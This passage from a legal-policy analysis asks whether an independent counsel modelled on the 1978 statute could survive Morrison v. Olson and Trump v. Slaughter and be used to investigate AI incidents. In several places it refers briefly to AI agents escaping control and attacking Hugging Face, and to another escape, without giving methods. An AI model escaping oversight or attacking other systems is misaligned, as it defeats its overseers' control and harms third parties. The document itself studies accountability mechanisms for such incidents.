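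In December 1987 Congress created a "permanent indefinite appropriation" for "all necessary expenses" of independent counsels' investigations and prosecutions, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *Applicability of provisions of this chapter*. The Justice Department could pay these expenses without a yearly vote in Congress or a fixed limit, so neither the Attorney General nor a hostile congressional majority could end an investigation by leaving it out of the next budget. Congress could repeal the appropriation only by passing another law.

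An AI investigator would benefit a great deal from this kind of funding. METR's team relied on free access to OpenAI's own models, whereas a counsel could have paid for another company's models. Congress's auditors reviewed counsels' spending but could not close an office for being too expensive, and the cost of the investigations later helped turn Congress against the law.

### Reports

A counsel had to cooperate with oversight by congressional committees. The committees could criticise an investigation and call the counsel to account for it, but they could not order it to stop. Until 1994, the counsel decided which reports to send Congress. Congress then required an annual report on the investigation's progress, which could leave out confidential matters.

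The counsel also had a duty to tell the House about possible grounds for impeachment, so Congress could act on evidence against a President even if the counsel never brought charges. The House cannot impeach the chief executive of an AI developer, so this duty would matter in an AI case only if federal officials were involved. A more useful duty would be to warn Congress or a safety agency about a continuing danger, such as a flaw that other developers' systems might share.

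When the investigation ended, the counsel had to give the Special Division a full account of the office's work. The judges decided how much to publish and could first let the people named in it respond. Until 1994, the account also had to include the reasons for not prosecuting. Congress removed that requirement that year, although Maskell's guide still lists it. A counsel could presumably have given reasons voluntarily. The public would especially need those reasons if an AI investigation ended without charges, so a new law should restore the duty.

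### Removal and termination

Section 596 required the Attorney General to make any dismissal personally. Congress had lowered the standard for removal to "good cause" after the Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management warned that the original standard made it "nearly impossible" to remove a prosecutor who abused the position. The statute did not define good cause, so the protection depended largely on how a court would read the phrase.

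An Attorney General who dismissed an independent counsel had to send the facts and grounds for the dismissal to the Special Division and both Judiciary Committees, which would normally publish them. Under the 1978 version of the law, the Special Division also heard the dismissed counsel's lawsuit. In 1987 Congress moved such suits to the federal district court in Washington and barred the division's members from hearing them, so that the judges who had chosen a counsel would not decide whether the dismissal was lawful.

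Even a lawful dismissal would not have ended the investigation, because section 593 required the Special Division to appoint a replacement to finish it. A President who repeated Nixon's firing of Cox would have gained little except delay and perhaps a more cautious successor.

A counsel had no fixed term. The office closed when the counsel reported that the work was done, or when the Special Division found it complete enough for the Justice Department to finish. From 1994 the division's judges had to consider closing the office after two years, after another two, and then every year. However, Maskell notes that the Supreme Court had ruled in *Morrison* that the judges could not use this power to remove a counsel while an investigation or court proceeding was still under way.

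Once an independent counsel was in office, the Attorney General had no direct way to end a case for political reasons. A case could still end in other ways. From 1983, the counsel could drop a matter without investigating it if Justice Department policy allowed. Trial judges could dismiss charges, and the President could pardon a suspect, a constitutional power that no statute could take away.

### Companies and their executives

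Apart from campaign officials, the list in section 591 did not cover people in private business. In 1981 the subcommittee complained that the list included members of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, but not the President's family. Congress did not add the family. To cover them or people in business, the Attorney General would have had to use the 1983 catch-all clause on conflicts of interest.

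This clause clearly could have covered a developer's executives, and probably the company too. It applied to any "person", a word that normally includes companies in federal statutes unless the context suggests otherwise. The law itself contains some contrary evidence. From 1987, for example, the rule that let suspects who were never charged recover some legal fees applied only to an "individual". But Congress may simply not have wanted to pay companies' legal fees.

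The type of conflict could have been a bigger obstacle. An Attorney General who owned shares in a developer would have had a financial conflict, and a chief executive who had funded the President's campaign might have created a political one. It is less clear that the clause covered a government that relied on the developer's models for defence or hoped the industry would boost the economy. These interests belong to the government as a whole, and an Attorney General could have denied that they created any conflict for the department.

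The law required the Attorney General to investigate a listed official ("shall") but only allowed the Attorney General to investigate anyone else ("may"). An Attorney General who admitted to a conflict could therefore still decline to open a preliminary investigation of a developer, and the Special Division might then never hear about the case.

A company could also become a suspect through its dealings with a listed official. One counsel, Donald Smaltz, investigated gifts to Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy from businesses that dealt with his department, and prosecuted an insurance company, Crop Growers. A developer that bribed a cabinet member to ignore an incident could have become a suspect in the same way. But this route would not have covered a containment failure in which no official was a suspect.

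A law for AI incidents would have to name developers and their senior executives directly. It could define developers by the computing power they use for training, as the FRONTIER bill does, and also cover any federal officials involved in the incident. It would also need a trigger other than a suspected crime. The law could start the process whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, and require the developer to preserve its records from then on.

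Congress would also have to decide who could request a counsel. If only the Attorney General could, a President could still protect a developer by preventing any request. Congress could instead give the power to one of its committees, or make the request automatic after certain incidents. But as Maskell points out, the Supreme Court in *Morrison* was reassured because judges could appoint a counsel only at the Attorney General's specific request. Taking the decision away from the Attorney General would make the office more independent but harder to defend in court.

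## Morrison v. Olson: why the Court upheld the law and why Scalia dissented

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the Constitution allows a prosecutor whom judges appoint and whom the President cannot freely dismiss. An AI counsel would depend on the same rule. But the justices had in mind an official with a single case to finish, so their reasons support some kinds of AI counsel much better than others.

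### The dispute over the Superfund documents

The case grew out of a dispute between Congress and President Ronald Reagan's administration. In 1982 two House subcommittees subpoenaed Environmental Protection Agency documents about the agency's enforcement of the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites. According to *In Re Sealed Case (three Cases)*, the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in the case, the House was concerned that the administration was spending money in ways that would help Republican candidates in that year's Senate elections. Reagan ordered the agency to withhold some of the documents because they contained sensitive information about law enforcement. The House held the agency's head in contempt, the administration sued the House, and in March 1983 the two sides agreed on limited access.

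Theodore Olson then headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and had advised Reagan on withholding the documents. On March 10, 1983, he testified about the affair to a House subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee investigated for two and a half years and suggested in a 3,000-page report that Olson's testimony had been false and misleading, and that two other officials, Edward Schmults and Carol Dinkins, had wrongly withheld documents from the committee. The committee's chairman asked the Attorney General, Edwin Meese, to seek an independent counsel for all three.

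The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section agreed that a counsel should investigate all three. Meese also consulted William Weld, a senior federal prosecutor, who recommended a counsel for Olson and Schmults, according to the Reagan Library's *Independent Counsel Investigations during the Reagan Administration* (2021). Meese instead decided that Schmults and Dinkins had lacked criminal intent, and requested a counsel for Olson alone. The Special Division appointed James McKay in April 1986. McKay soon resigned, and on May 29 the judges replaced him with his deputy, Alexia Morrison.

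Morrison failed to get Schmults and Dinkins added as suspects, but the judges let her examine whether Olson had conspired with them. In 1987 she had a grand jury subpoena all three. They argued that the independent counsel law was unconstitutional and refused to testify. A district court upheld the law and held them in contempt, which allowed them to appeal. Morrison had turned down a backup appointment from the Justice Department, so her case would have ended if they had won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Charges in Case of Ex-Aide in Justice Dept* (1988).

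In 1988 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the law by two votes to one. Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that Morrison's authority was so broad that she was a principal officer, whom only the President could appoint, with the Senate's consent. Even if she was an inferior officer, he thought, Congress could neither let judges appoint a prosecutor nor protect one from dismissal. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *In Re Sealed Case (Three Cases)*, would have upheld the law. She wrote that the counsel had "a circumscribed mission, but a full arsenal to accomplish that mission", and thought the limits on the mission mattered more.

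The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on June 29, 1988. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority, Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part. About two months later, Morrison announced that she would not charge Olson because his testimony was "literally true, even if potentially misleading". She deserves credit for dropping a weak prosecution just after winning a landmark case, but Olson had spent two years under investigation over testimony that was more than five years old by the time she finished.

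### Was the counsel an inferior officer?

The Constitution does not say where the line falls between principal and inferior officers, and Rehnquist declined to draw it exactly. He gave four reasons for thinking that Morrison was clearly an inferior officer:

1. **Removal.** A higher executive official, the Attorney General, could dismiss her, although only for cause.
2. **Duties.** She could investigate and prosecute certain federal crimes, but she could not make policy for the government and had no administrative work beyond running her own office.
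3. **Jurisdiction.** The 1978 law covered only certain officials and serious crimes, and she could act only within the case that the Special Division had given her at the Attorney General's request.
4. **Tenure.** She had no fixed end date, but she held office for a single task and would leave when it was done.

Rehnquist did not say how much weight each factor carried or whether an office had to satisfy all four. He cited as support an 1898 case in which the Court had let an executive official appoint a vice-consul to stand in temporarily for a consul. The comparison is not very close because, as Silberman had pointed out, a vice-consul fills in for an absent superior, whereas the 1978 law took the whole case away from the Attorney General.

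In his dissent, Scalia argued that an inferior officer was one who took orders from another officer. He cited Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary, which gives "subordinate" as one meaning of "inferior", and noted that the Constitution uses the same word for the courts below the Supreme Court. Because the 1978 law gave the counsel "independent authority", he concluded that she was nobody's subordinate. Rehnquist admitted that she might not be subordinate to the Attorney General, but said the power to remove her showed that she was "to some degree" lower in rank.

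Scalia had a good answer to this. Morrison was harder to dismiss than most cabinet members, whom the President can dismiss at will, so it is strange to treat the power to remove her as evidence that she was an inferior officer. He also attacked the other factors. Within her case, Morrison had nearly all the Attorney General's powers. The ambassador to Luxembourg is a principal officer even though Luxembourg is small. Morrison had already served for two years, as long as many cabinet members.

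Rehnquist's best precedent was probably *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the Court had called the Watergate special prosecutor a "subordinate officer" even though his powers were similar to the independent counsel's. Scalia replied that the Attorney General could have ended that prosecutor's independence by changing a regulation. Congress had passed the 1978 law to prevent this, so the precedent does not help Rehnquist much.

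Scalia's definition does not settle every case either, because he conceded that some officials who have a superior are still principal officers. Ambassadors, for instance, answer to the Secretary of State, yet the Constitution requires the President to appoint them with the Senate's consent. Scalia would therefore need another test to classify a counsel who did take orders from the Attorney General.

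### Could judges appoint an executive official?

Congress may let courts and department heads appoint inferior officers, but Silberman had read this as letting courts appoint only court officials and department heads only their own staff. If courts could appoint executive officials, he warned, a Congress that disliked the President's farm policy could have a court choose every Agriculture Department official below the Secretary.

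Rehnquist saw no such restriction in the text. Congress could let one branch appoint another's officers, unless this impaired the other branch's constitutional functions or was "incongruous" with the normal work of the courts. He found nothing incongruous about judges choosing a prosecutor. Courts already appointed private lawyers to prosecute people who disobeyed court orders, and they filled temporary vacancies among the US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. Because Congress was worried about the executive investigating itself, he thought the courts were the most logical place to put the power. The law also barred the Special Division's judges from hearing cases involving a counsel they had appointed.

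This limit would probably have prevented Silberman's takeover of the Agriculture Department, but it is vague. In a footnote, Rehnquist suggested that judges may be especially well qualified to choose prosecutors because they see them at work. He said judges would have no such special knowledge if a law had them appoint officials in the Agriculture Department or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

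That footnote is awkward for an AI counsel. The person best able to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face may be an engineer, but judges know as little about training AI models as they do about regulating energy. If Congress asked them to choose a technical investigator with no power to prosecute, the appointment would look more like Rehnquist's example of one judges are not qualified to make. Congress would be on safer constitutional ground if it had them choose an experienced prosecutor, who could then hire engineers.

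### Did the Special Division go beyond a judge's job?

Article III of the Constitution limits federal judges to deciding legal cases, and Congress generally cannot give them executive or administrative work. Olson argued that the 1978 law gave them such work. Rehnquist replied that the power to choose a counsel came from the Constitution's rules on appointments, and that the power to define the counsel's jurisdiction came with it. Most of the Special Division's other tasks were either passive, such as receiving reports, or similar to what judges already did in supervising grand juries.

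Rehnquist was "more doubtful" about the judges' power to close a counsel's office. The appeals court had feared that judges could use it to control the pace and depth of an investigation. Rehnquist avoided the problem by reading the power narrowly, as a way to remove from the public payroll a counsel who had finished the work but would not admit it.

Rehnquist also warned the Special Division against exceeding its powers. The Division had issued orders that appeared to exempt counsels from conflict-of-interest laws, and had reportedly told another counsel to postpone part of an investigation until a state prosecution ended. Judges overseeing an AI counsel might be tempted to order a similar delay, since a state such as California could be suing the same developer over the same incident. Under *Morrison*, the counsel and the state's lawyers would have to coordinate, or a court hearing one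 of their cases would have to resolve the conflict.

The ruling also makes costs difficult to control. Congress could not safely ask the judges to decide whether an expensive set of experiments was worthwhile, because the judges would then be supervising the investigation.

### Did protection from removal stop the President from doing his job?

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had struck down a law under which the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss certain postmasters. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, because their work was partly legislative and judicial. Olson's side argued that a prosecutor's work was purely executive, so the President had to be able to dismiss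 the counsel at will.

Rehnquist wrote that the "real question" was whether a limit on removal would "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty". The official's functions still mattered but were no longer decisive.

The law met this test. Unlike in *Myers*, Congress had not given itself any role in dismissing the officer. The counsel had limited jurisdiction and tenure and did not make policy, and the Attorney General could still dismiss her for misconduct. Rehnquist also noted that members of several agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, had similar protection from removal and brought civil enforcement cases. This comparison has lost most of its force since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

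Much of this reasoning relies on the same facts that made Morrison an inferior officer, so an AI counsel who failed the four-factor test would probably lose the argument about removal too.

### Did the law as a whole take too much from the President?

Rehnquist also considered whether the 1978 law went too far as a whole, even if each part was acceptable. He conceded that it reduced the President's control over some prosecutions. But neither Congress nor the courts had taken over that control, and in his view the executive kept enough of it. He noted that the Attorney General could refuse to request a counsel and could dismiss one for cause, that the counsel's jurisdiction was tied to the Attorney General's request, and that the counsel had to follow Justice Department policy where possible.

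The last of these was weak, as Scalia pointed out, because the counsel decided what was possible. But the power to refuse was substantial. Scalia argued that the Attorney General had little choice, since he could hardly claim that a 3,000-page report contained no reasonable grounds for further investigation. That may have been true of Olson, but it was clearly not true of Schmults and Dinkins, whom Meese refused to refer to the counsel against his own department's advice.

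### Scalia's argument from executive power

Scalia thought the majority should have begun with the separation of powers, the division of government among Congress, the President and the courts. His main argument was short:

1. Prosecuting crimes, and investigating whether to prosecute them, is purely executive.
2. The 1978 law takes away the President's exclusive control of some prosecutions.
3. The Constitution gives the President *all* of the executive power, so the law is void.

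This view of the presidency is now called the unitary executive theory. In *Morrison v. Olson and the triumph of the unitary executive theory*, Chemerinsky traces its modern form to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts and Samuel Alito, who now sit on the Supreme Court.

Rehnquist agreed that prosecutors do executive work and that the law reduced the President's control, so he and Scalia mainly disagreed about the third step. Rehnquist took Scalia to mean that the President must be able to dismiss at will every official who exercises any executive power. He wrote that this was "more than the text will bear". It also conflicted with *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Court had let Congress protect a junior naval engineer from dismissal.

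Scalia answered that he had never claimed this. He accepted that Congress could protect inferior officers from removal, as long as they worked under a superior whom the President could dismiss at will. Refusing supervision would then be a valid cause for removal. His position was therefore more moderate than Rehnquist made it sound, and the majority never directly explained why a federal prosecutor should be free from all supervision.

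Scalia also had the stronger argument about the Attorney General's power to dismiss the counsel for cause. Rehnquist called this power the executive's most important means of controlling the counsel, but Congress had restricted dismissal to prevent such control. Scalia compared Rehnquist's claim to calling shackles "an effective means of locomotion".

The historical evidence gives Scalia less support. Ginsburg had pointed out in the appeals court that early federal prosecution was decentralised and that private lawyers did the work for fees. She doubted that the founders thought the President had to control every prosecution. Silberman replied that the first Congress had considered letting courts appoint federal prosecutors but gave that power to the President instead. Presidents may well have supervised early prosecutors only loosely, but this does not show that the founders would have accepted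 a prosecutor the President could not dismiss.

An earlier case also weakens Scalia's comparison with the courts. He wrote that if Congress gave even a little judicial power to people who were not proper federal judges, the Court would strike the law down without asking how much. Yet in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the Court had let a federal agency decide some ordinary legal claims after weighing how far this intruded on the courts. Ginsburg had used the same approach to defend the independent counsel.

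Scalia also said that the Court should not give Congress the usual benefit of the doubt, because Congress and the President disagreed about the law. However, Reagan had signed its renewal only months earlier. In a statement on the day of the ruling, the White House said that Reagan had supported the law's goal but doubted that its procedures were constitutional (Reagan Library, 1988). Reagan had therefore not fully accepted the law, but he had done little to stop it.

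The biggest problem with Rehnquist's opinion is that he did not say how much control a President must keep. Scalia asked why Congress, if it could protect a prosecutor from removal at will, could not do the same for an assistant secretary of defence in charge of buying weapons. Rehnquist's test would probably preserve the President's power to remove that official at will, because the official makes policy. But the test gives Congress little guidance on officials who fall between these two examples, and an AI counsel could easily be one of them.

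Scalia's rule is much clearer, but it leaves the President's own prosecutors in charge when the President's associates are suspects. He accepted this as a drawback of the constitutional system. Congress could impeach a President who failed to enforce the law, voters could replace him, and political pressure had produced special prosecutors for Watergate and for Teapot Dome, a bribery scandal of the 1920s, without a permanent law. But these checks work only if the public learns enough to be angry, and much of the evidence about an AI incident may be secret.

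### One target and no budget limit

Scalia ended with a warning about fairness, quoting a 1940 speech in which Attorney General Robert Jackson said that the greatest danger in a prosecutor's power was "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with. Ordinary prosecutors have many cases and limited money, so they have to decide whether each case is worth continuing. An independent counsel started with a named suspect and had no other cases.

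The counsel also had no fixed budget. Scalia noted that four counsels had spent almost $5 million between May 1986 and August 1987, about a tenth of what Congress gave the department's entire Criminal Division each year. He expected counsels to recruit lawyers willing to put their careers on hold to pursue one person. He also argued that voters could hold nobody accountable if the judges chose a partisan opponent of the President.

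Scalia said he was not accusing Morrison, whose integrity he praised. He thought abuse would be rare. The more common danger, which three former attorneys general had described in a brief to the Court, was that an honest counsel would gradually lose perspective. Such a counsel might begin to see a serious crime in what other prosecutors would dismiss as a technical violation.

The majority hardly answered this objection. Rehnquist made the general points that the Attorney General could dismiss a counsel for misconduct and that the counsel had to follow Justice Department policy where possible. Neither rule would do much to restrain a diligent counsel who kept pursuing a case for too long. Rehnquist also read the power to close a counsel's office so narrowly that he removed one of the few checks the law might have supplied.

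Still, Scalia's warning is a better argument against passing such a law than for striking it down. It also partly applies to the Watergate prosecutors, whom he cited as proof that the older system worked, because they too were hired to investigate one scandal. The main difference was that the executive could dismiss them more easily, as Nixon did when he had Cox fired.

An AI law could reduce the danger by having the counsel investigate an event instead of a person. The counsel would begin by asking why the agents escaped, and might conclude that nobody had committed a crime. But a prosecutor who has spent two years and several million dollars on that question may feel some pressure to charge somebody. An engineer who had misconfigured the test might not be able to afford years of legal defense, as OpenAI could.

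### A counsel for one AI incident

Suppose Congress revived the 1978 law and extended it to AI developers, and the Attorney General then requested a counsel for the Hugging Face attack. Under Rehnquist's four factors, that counsel would have about as strong a case as Morrison for being an inferior officer.

The rule on removal could be the same. The counsel's duties would be limited to investigation and prosecution, and a final report recommending safety measures would probably not change this, since the recommendations would not be binding. Letting the counsel set testing rules for other companies or order OpenAI to suspend a model would be riskier, because those are policy decisions.

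The counsel's jurisdiction would cover only the attack and related matters, not a separate escape at Anthropic or Meta. The counsel's tenure would end with the investigation. Rehnquist accepted that Morrison had no deadline, so even several years of technical work should not matter as long as it remained a single task.

A court would then have to decide whether the President needed more control over this counsel than over Morrison. He would need less in one respect, because investigating a private company would not usually have the effect Scalia feared, which was that the threat of investigation would intimidate the President's advisers and weaken him in disputes with Congress.

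The case for independence would be weaker in another respect. Rehnquist thought it logical for judges to appoint the counsel when the executive would otherwise be investigating itself, so if the suspect is a company, Congress would need to show that the executive has a conflict of interest. It could, for example, limit the law to incidents in which the government was using the developer's model or the developer had close ties to senior officials.

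National security would be a harder problem. Scalia objected that the 1978 law let the counsel, not the President, decide whether a conviction was worth revealing secret information. He also mentioned a counsel who had subpoenaed Canada's former ambassador and caused considerable tension between Canada and the United States. The D.C. Circuit noted that the State Department had strenuously opposed that subpoena.

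If a developer's agents escaped while working for the Pentagon, decisions like these would arise constantly. A court applying Rehnquist's test could conclude that the President's need for control was much greater than in Olson's case. Unfortunately, an independent counsel would also be most useful in such an incident.

### A standing AI counsel

Congress might prefer a permanent AI counsel with authority over every serious incident. The office could keep its technical staff together, learn from one case to the next and start work without the 1978 law's long preliminary stage. This design seems better in practice, but it is considerably worse under *Morrison*.

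Only the removal factor would stay the same for a standing counsel. The counsel would have to choose which incidents to pursue, and in an industry with so few leading developers, those choices would amount to enforcement policy. The counsel would also manage a permanent organisation. The office's jurisdiction would come from a general definition of an AI incident rather than a request about particular facts. The office would most clearly fail the tenure factor. Rehnquist distinguished Morrison from other prosecutors because she had "no ongoing responsibilities" beyond her assignment, but a standing office would exist mainly to carry out such responsibilities.

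Such a counsel would therefore fail on tenure, probably on jurisdiction and possibly on duties. That would leave only the Attorney General's power of removal, the factor Scalia attacked most effectively.

The judges' role would also be harder to defend if the office were a standing one. Rehnquist let them define Morrison's jurisdiction partly because Congress had created a temporary office whose duties depended on the facts of each case. The statute would already define a standing office's duties. If the judges decided which new incidents the counsel could take on, they would start to look like the counsel's supervisors.

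If a court found the standing counsel to be a principal officer, judges could not appoint the counsel. The President would have to make the appointment with the Senate's consent, and Congress would then need to protect a principal officer from removal. That looks very difficult now that the Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

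Making the office permanent would not necessarily make the counsel a principal officer. Rehnquist cited an earlier case that classed United States commissioners as inferior officers. Commissioners could issue warrants and start some prosecutions, and their job was not created for a single case. But Scalia pointed out that the district courts controlled their work. If the Attorney General had similar control over an AI counsel, the office might be lawful, but it would lose most of its independence.

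Congress could perhaps get some of the benefits of a permanent office by employing technical experts as civil servants and having judges appoint a new counsel for each incident. Rehnquist's majority looked at each counsel's task separately, so this arrangement would fit the four factors much better than a standing counsel would. Silberman might have objected that the temporary appointments added up to one powerful office, since he noted that several counsels were already working at once. Congress would also have to decide who employed the experts between incidents. If they worked for a department under the President, the President could cut their number or reassign them before the next counsel needed them.

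## Whether protection from removal survives Trump v. Slaughter

The third premise is that the Constitution allows judges to appoint an investigator whom the President cannot freely dismiss. *Morrison* is still the best authority for this, because the Supreme Court has never overruled it. But the Court narrowed *Morrison* in four cases between 1997 and 2021, and in June 2026 it adopted a view of presidential power close to the one in Scalia's dissent. A prosecutor for AI incidents who was protected from removal would now probably lose in the Supreme Court. An investigator who could only gather evidence and report to Congress would have a better chance.

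### How the Court narrowed *Morrison*

Nine years after Scalia's dissent, the Court adopted much of his definition of an inferior officer in *Edmond v. United States* (1997), a case about civilian judges on the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court. Writing for the Court, Scalia held that inferior officers are those who are directed and supervised by officials whom the President has appointed with the Senate's consent. The judges met this test because a Transportation Department lawyer could take them off the court without giving a reason, and a higher military court could reverse their decisions. Rehnquist, who had written *Morrison*, joined the opinion.

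In *Edmond*, Scalia did not overrule *Morrison*, but he noted that Rehnquist had never offered his four factors as a definitive test of who is an inferior officer. An independent counsel would probably not qualify as one under *Edmond*, because the office was designed so that nobody directed the counsel's work.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that Congress had created to supervise the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. Chief Justice John Roberts held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. The 1978 law had only one layer, since the President could dismiss the Attorney General at will, so the decision left *Morrison*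 in place.

In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down a director's protection from removal because she ran the agency alone. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President can normally dismiss executive officials at will, with two exceptions. One came from *Humphrey's Executor* and covered expert commissions. The other came mainly from *Morrison* and covered "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

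Roberts also explained why the director did not fit the *Morrison* exception, and his reasoning counts against an AI counsel. He conceded that Morrison had wielded core executive power, but wrote that it was "trained inward" on senior officials, in one matter where the Justice Department might have a conflict of interest. The director, by contrast, could act against millions of private citizens and businesses. An AI counsel would investigate only one incident, but the main target would be a private company. Congress could bring the counsel closer to Roberts's description of Morrison's role by limiting the law to incidents that also involved federal officials.

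*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whose rulings no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court held that inferior officers cannot have this unreviewable power. It fixed the problem by letting the head of the Patent Office review the rulings, and it left the judges' protection from removal in place. The Attorney General likewise could not overrule an independent counsel's decision to charge someone or to close a case.

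None of these four cases involved a prosecutor, so the Court never had to decide whether Morrison herself would still count as an inferior officer.

### The ruling in *Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one President. The President cannot enforce every law himself, so he needs officers to help him, but the power they use is still his. In Roberts's view, the President can answer to the voters for what these officers do only if he can dismiss them.

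Roberts relied heavily on a debate in the first Congress. In 1789 the House deleted a clause saying that the Secretary of Foreign Affairs was "to be removable by the President", because it might have implied that Congress was granting a power the President already had. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two other justices, replied that the House had considered only whether the President had the power at all, not whether Congress could limit it. She also pointed out that the Constitution mentions no way of removing officials except impeachment, and that Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even senior officials. Her arguments make the history look less settled than Roberts claimed, but an AI counsel would probably have to defend the office before the same justices who rejected those arguments.

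Roberts rejected the view, taken in *Humphrey's Executor*, that the Federal Trade Commission's work is partly legislative and partly judicial. The commission issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and he held that all of this is executive. He wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court was overruling it.

Roberts treated *Morrison* differently, citing it to support his own argument. In a footnote in that case, Rehnquist had acknowledged that the commission's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. Rehnquist had also refused to let the outcome depend on "rigid categories" such as "quasi-judicial", and Roberts endorsed that too, "at least for inferior officers". He did not overrule *Morrison* or call it wrong, although he also quoted Scalia's dissent with approval.

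Sotomayor saw *Morrison* as an extension of *Humphrey's Executor*. If she is right, the 2026 ruling removed much of *Morrison*'s legal basis. Roberts disagreed, arguing that *Morrison* had already abandoned the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. His view helps the independent counsel, because *Morrison* can then presumably survive without it.

Rehnquist's test in Morrison, whether a limit on dismissal impedes the President's ability to perform his duties, probably has little support on the present Court. Slaughter's lawyers proposed a similar test, whether Congress had acted reasonably, and Roberts called it "neither limiting nor much of a principle".

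### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. In August 2025, Trump had sent Cook a letter declaring her removed from office because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Lower courts let her stay in office while she sued.

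The justices ruled five to four for Cook. They upheld the governors' protection from removal and held that Trump had broken the statute by giving her no notice or chance to respond, according to *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from the libertarian legal group Pacific Legal Foundation.

The exception rests on history. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that the First and Second Banks of the United States had influenced monetary policy without being fully under the President's control. An AI investigator has no similar predecessor. Supporters of an independent counsel could point to the private lawyers who handled many early federal prosecutions, since Roberts left open the status of some "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". But he also described prosecution as quintessentially executive, so this argument would be hard to win.

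*Cook* is more helpful for showing what protection from removal is worth where it survives. The ruling was narrow, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but it gives a protected official a procedural right as well as a list of permitted reasons for removal. If an AI counsel had similar protection, the Attorney General might have to explain the accusation and hear the counsel's reply before removing the counsel. That would make it harder to fire the counsel suddenly on a pretext just before an embarrassing indictment.

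### Whether the ruling covers inferior officers

On a narrow reading, *Slaughter* applies only to principal officers, such as members of the Federal Trade Commission, and leaves *Morrison* in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, supported this reading in a separate opinion, describing the ruling as one about "principal officers". Roberts also wrote that the Court was not deciding "the fate of officials not before us".

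In *Slaughter's Silence*, published in Lawfare the day after the ruling, Bednar (2026) called the narrow reading the only defensible one. He pointed out that the justices had agreed to decide only whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which was about principal officers. Different precedents govern inferior officers. One is *Perkins*, the 1886 case about the naval engineer, which Roberts did not mention. It would be strange for the Court to abolish such an old rule without discussing it.

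The broad reading rests on Roberts's choice of words. He rarely used the terms "principal officer" and "inferior officer". Instead he wrote, "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." An inferior officer is a subordinate. Roberts also quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the President down to "the lowest officers", and relied on *Myers*, which was about a postmaster, an inferior officer. Earlier rulings had included reassurances for lower officials. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, for example, Roberts had written that the decision cast no doubt on the civil service. Bednar notes that *Slaughter* has no such passage.

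Roberts also wrote that the courts, like Congress, may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Opponents of an AI counsel would certainly quote this line against a prosecutor chosen by judges. But Roberts was probably thinking of judges who reinstate officials, not judges who appoint them, because a district judge had ordered the government to let Slaughter return to work. Even on that interpretation, the line would hurt a dismissed counsel, who would need a court order to get the job back.

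Sotomayor thought the majority's logic gave little reason to limit the ruling to principal officers, because inferior officers use executive power too. She noted that the government had not denied this at oral argument. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says the ruling does not directly address inferior officers but allows for arguments about them.

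According to the Congressional Research Service, it remains unclear whether the President can directly dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head or a court appointed, and whether Congress can limit such a dismissal or even set a procedure for it. An AI counsel modelled on the one in Morrison would depend on the answers to both questions.

The narrow reading seems better, but it would not necessarily preserve an AI counsel's protection from removal. The most convincing reason for it, which another Lawfare article gives and Scalia accepted in *Morrison*, is that the President still controls a protected inferior officer through a superior who can override the officer's decisions. This reasoning works well for a naval engineer or a civil servant, but not for an independent counsel, whose decisions the Attorney General could not override.

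*Perkins* is also a poor fit because a department head had appointed the officer in that case. Only *Morrison* upheld job protection for a prosecutor appointed by judges.

Some of the strongest supporters of presidential power asked the Court for less than the broad reading would give them. One was Edwin Meese, who as Attorney General had requested the counsel in Olson's case. Meese, Mukasey and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, argued that the President must be able to dismiss "principal and superior officers" at will. They used "superior officers" to mean those whose jobs are important enough to require the Senate's consent. But they included US attorneys, and an AI counsel would have at least as much power over a case as a US attorney.

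### The dismissal of court-appointed US attorneys

No court appears to have directly decided since June whether *Slaughter* ended inferior officers' protection from removal. The closest dispute concerns US attorneys appointed by judges. Normally the President chooses US attorneys and the Senate confirms them. If a temporary appointment expires before the Senate confirms someone, the district's judges can appoint a US attorney to serve "until the vacancy is filled".

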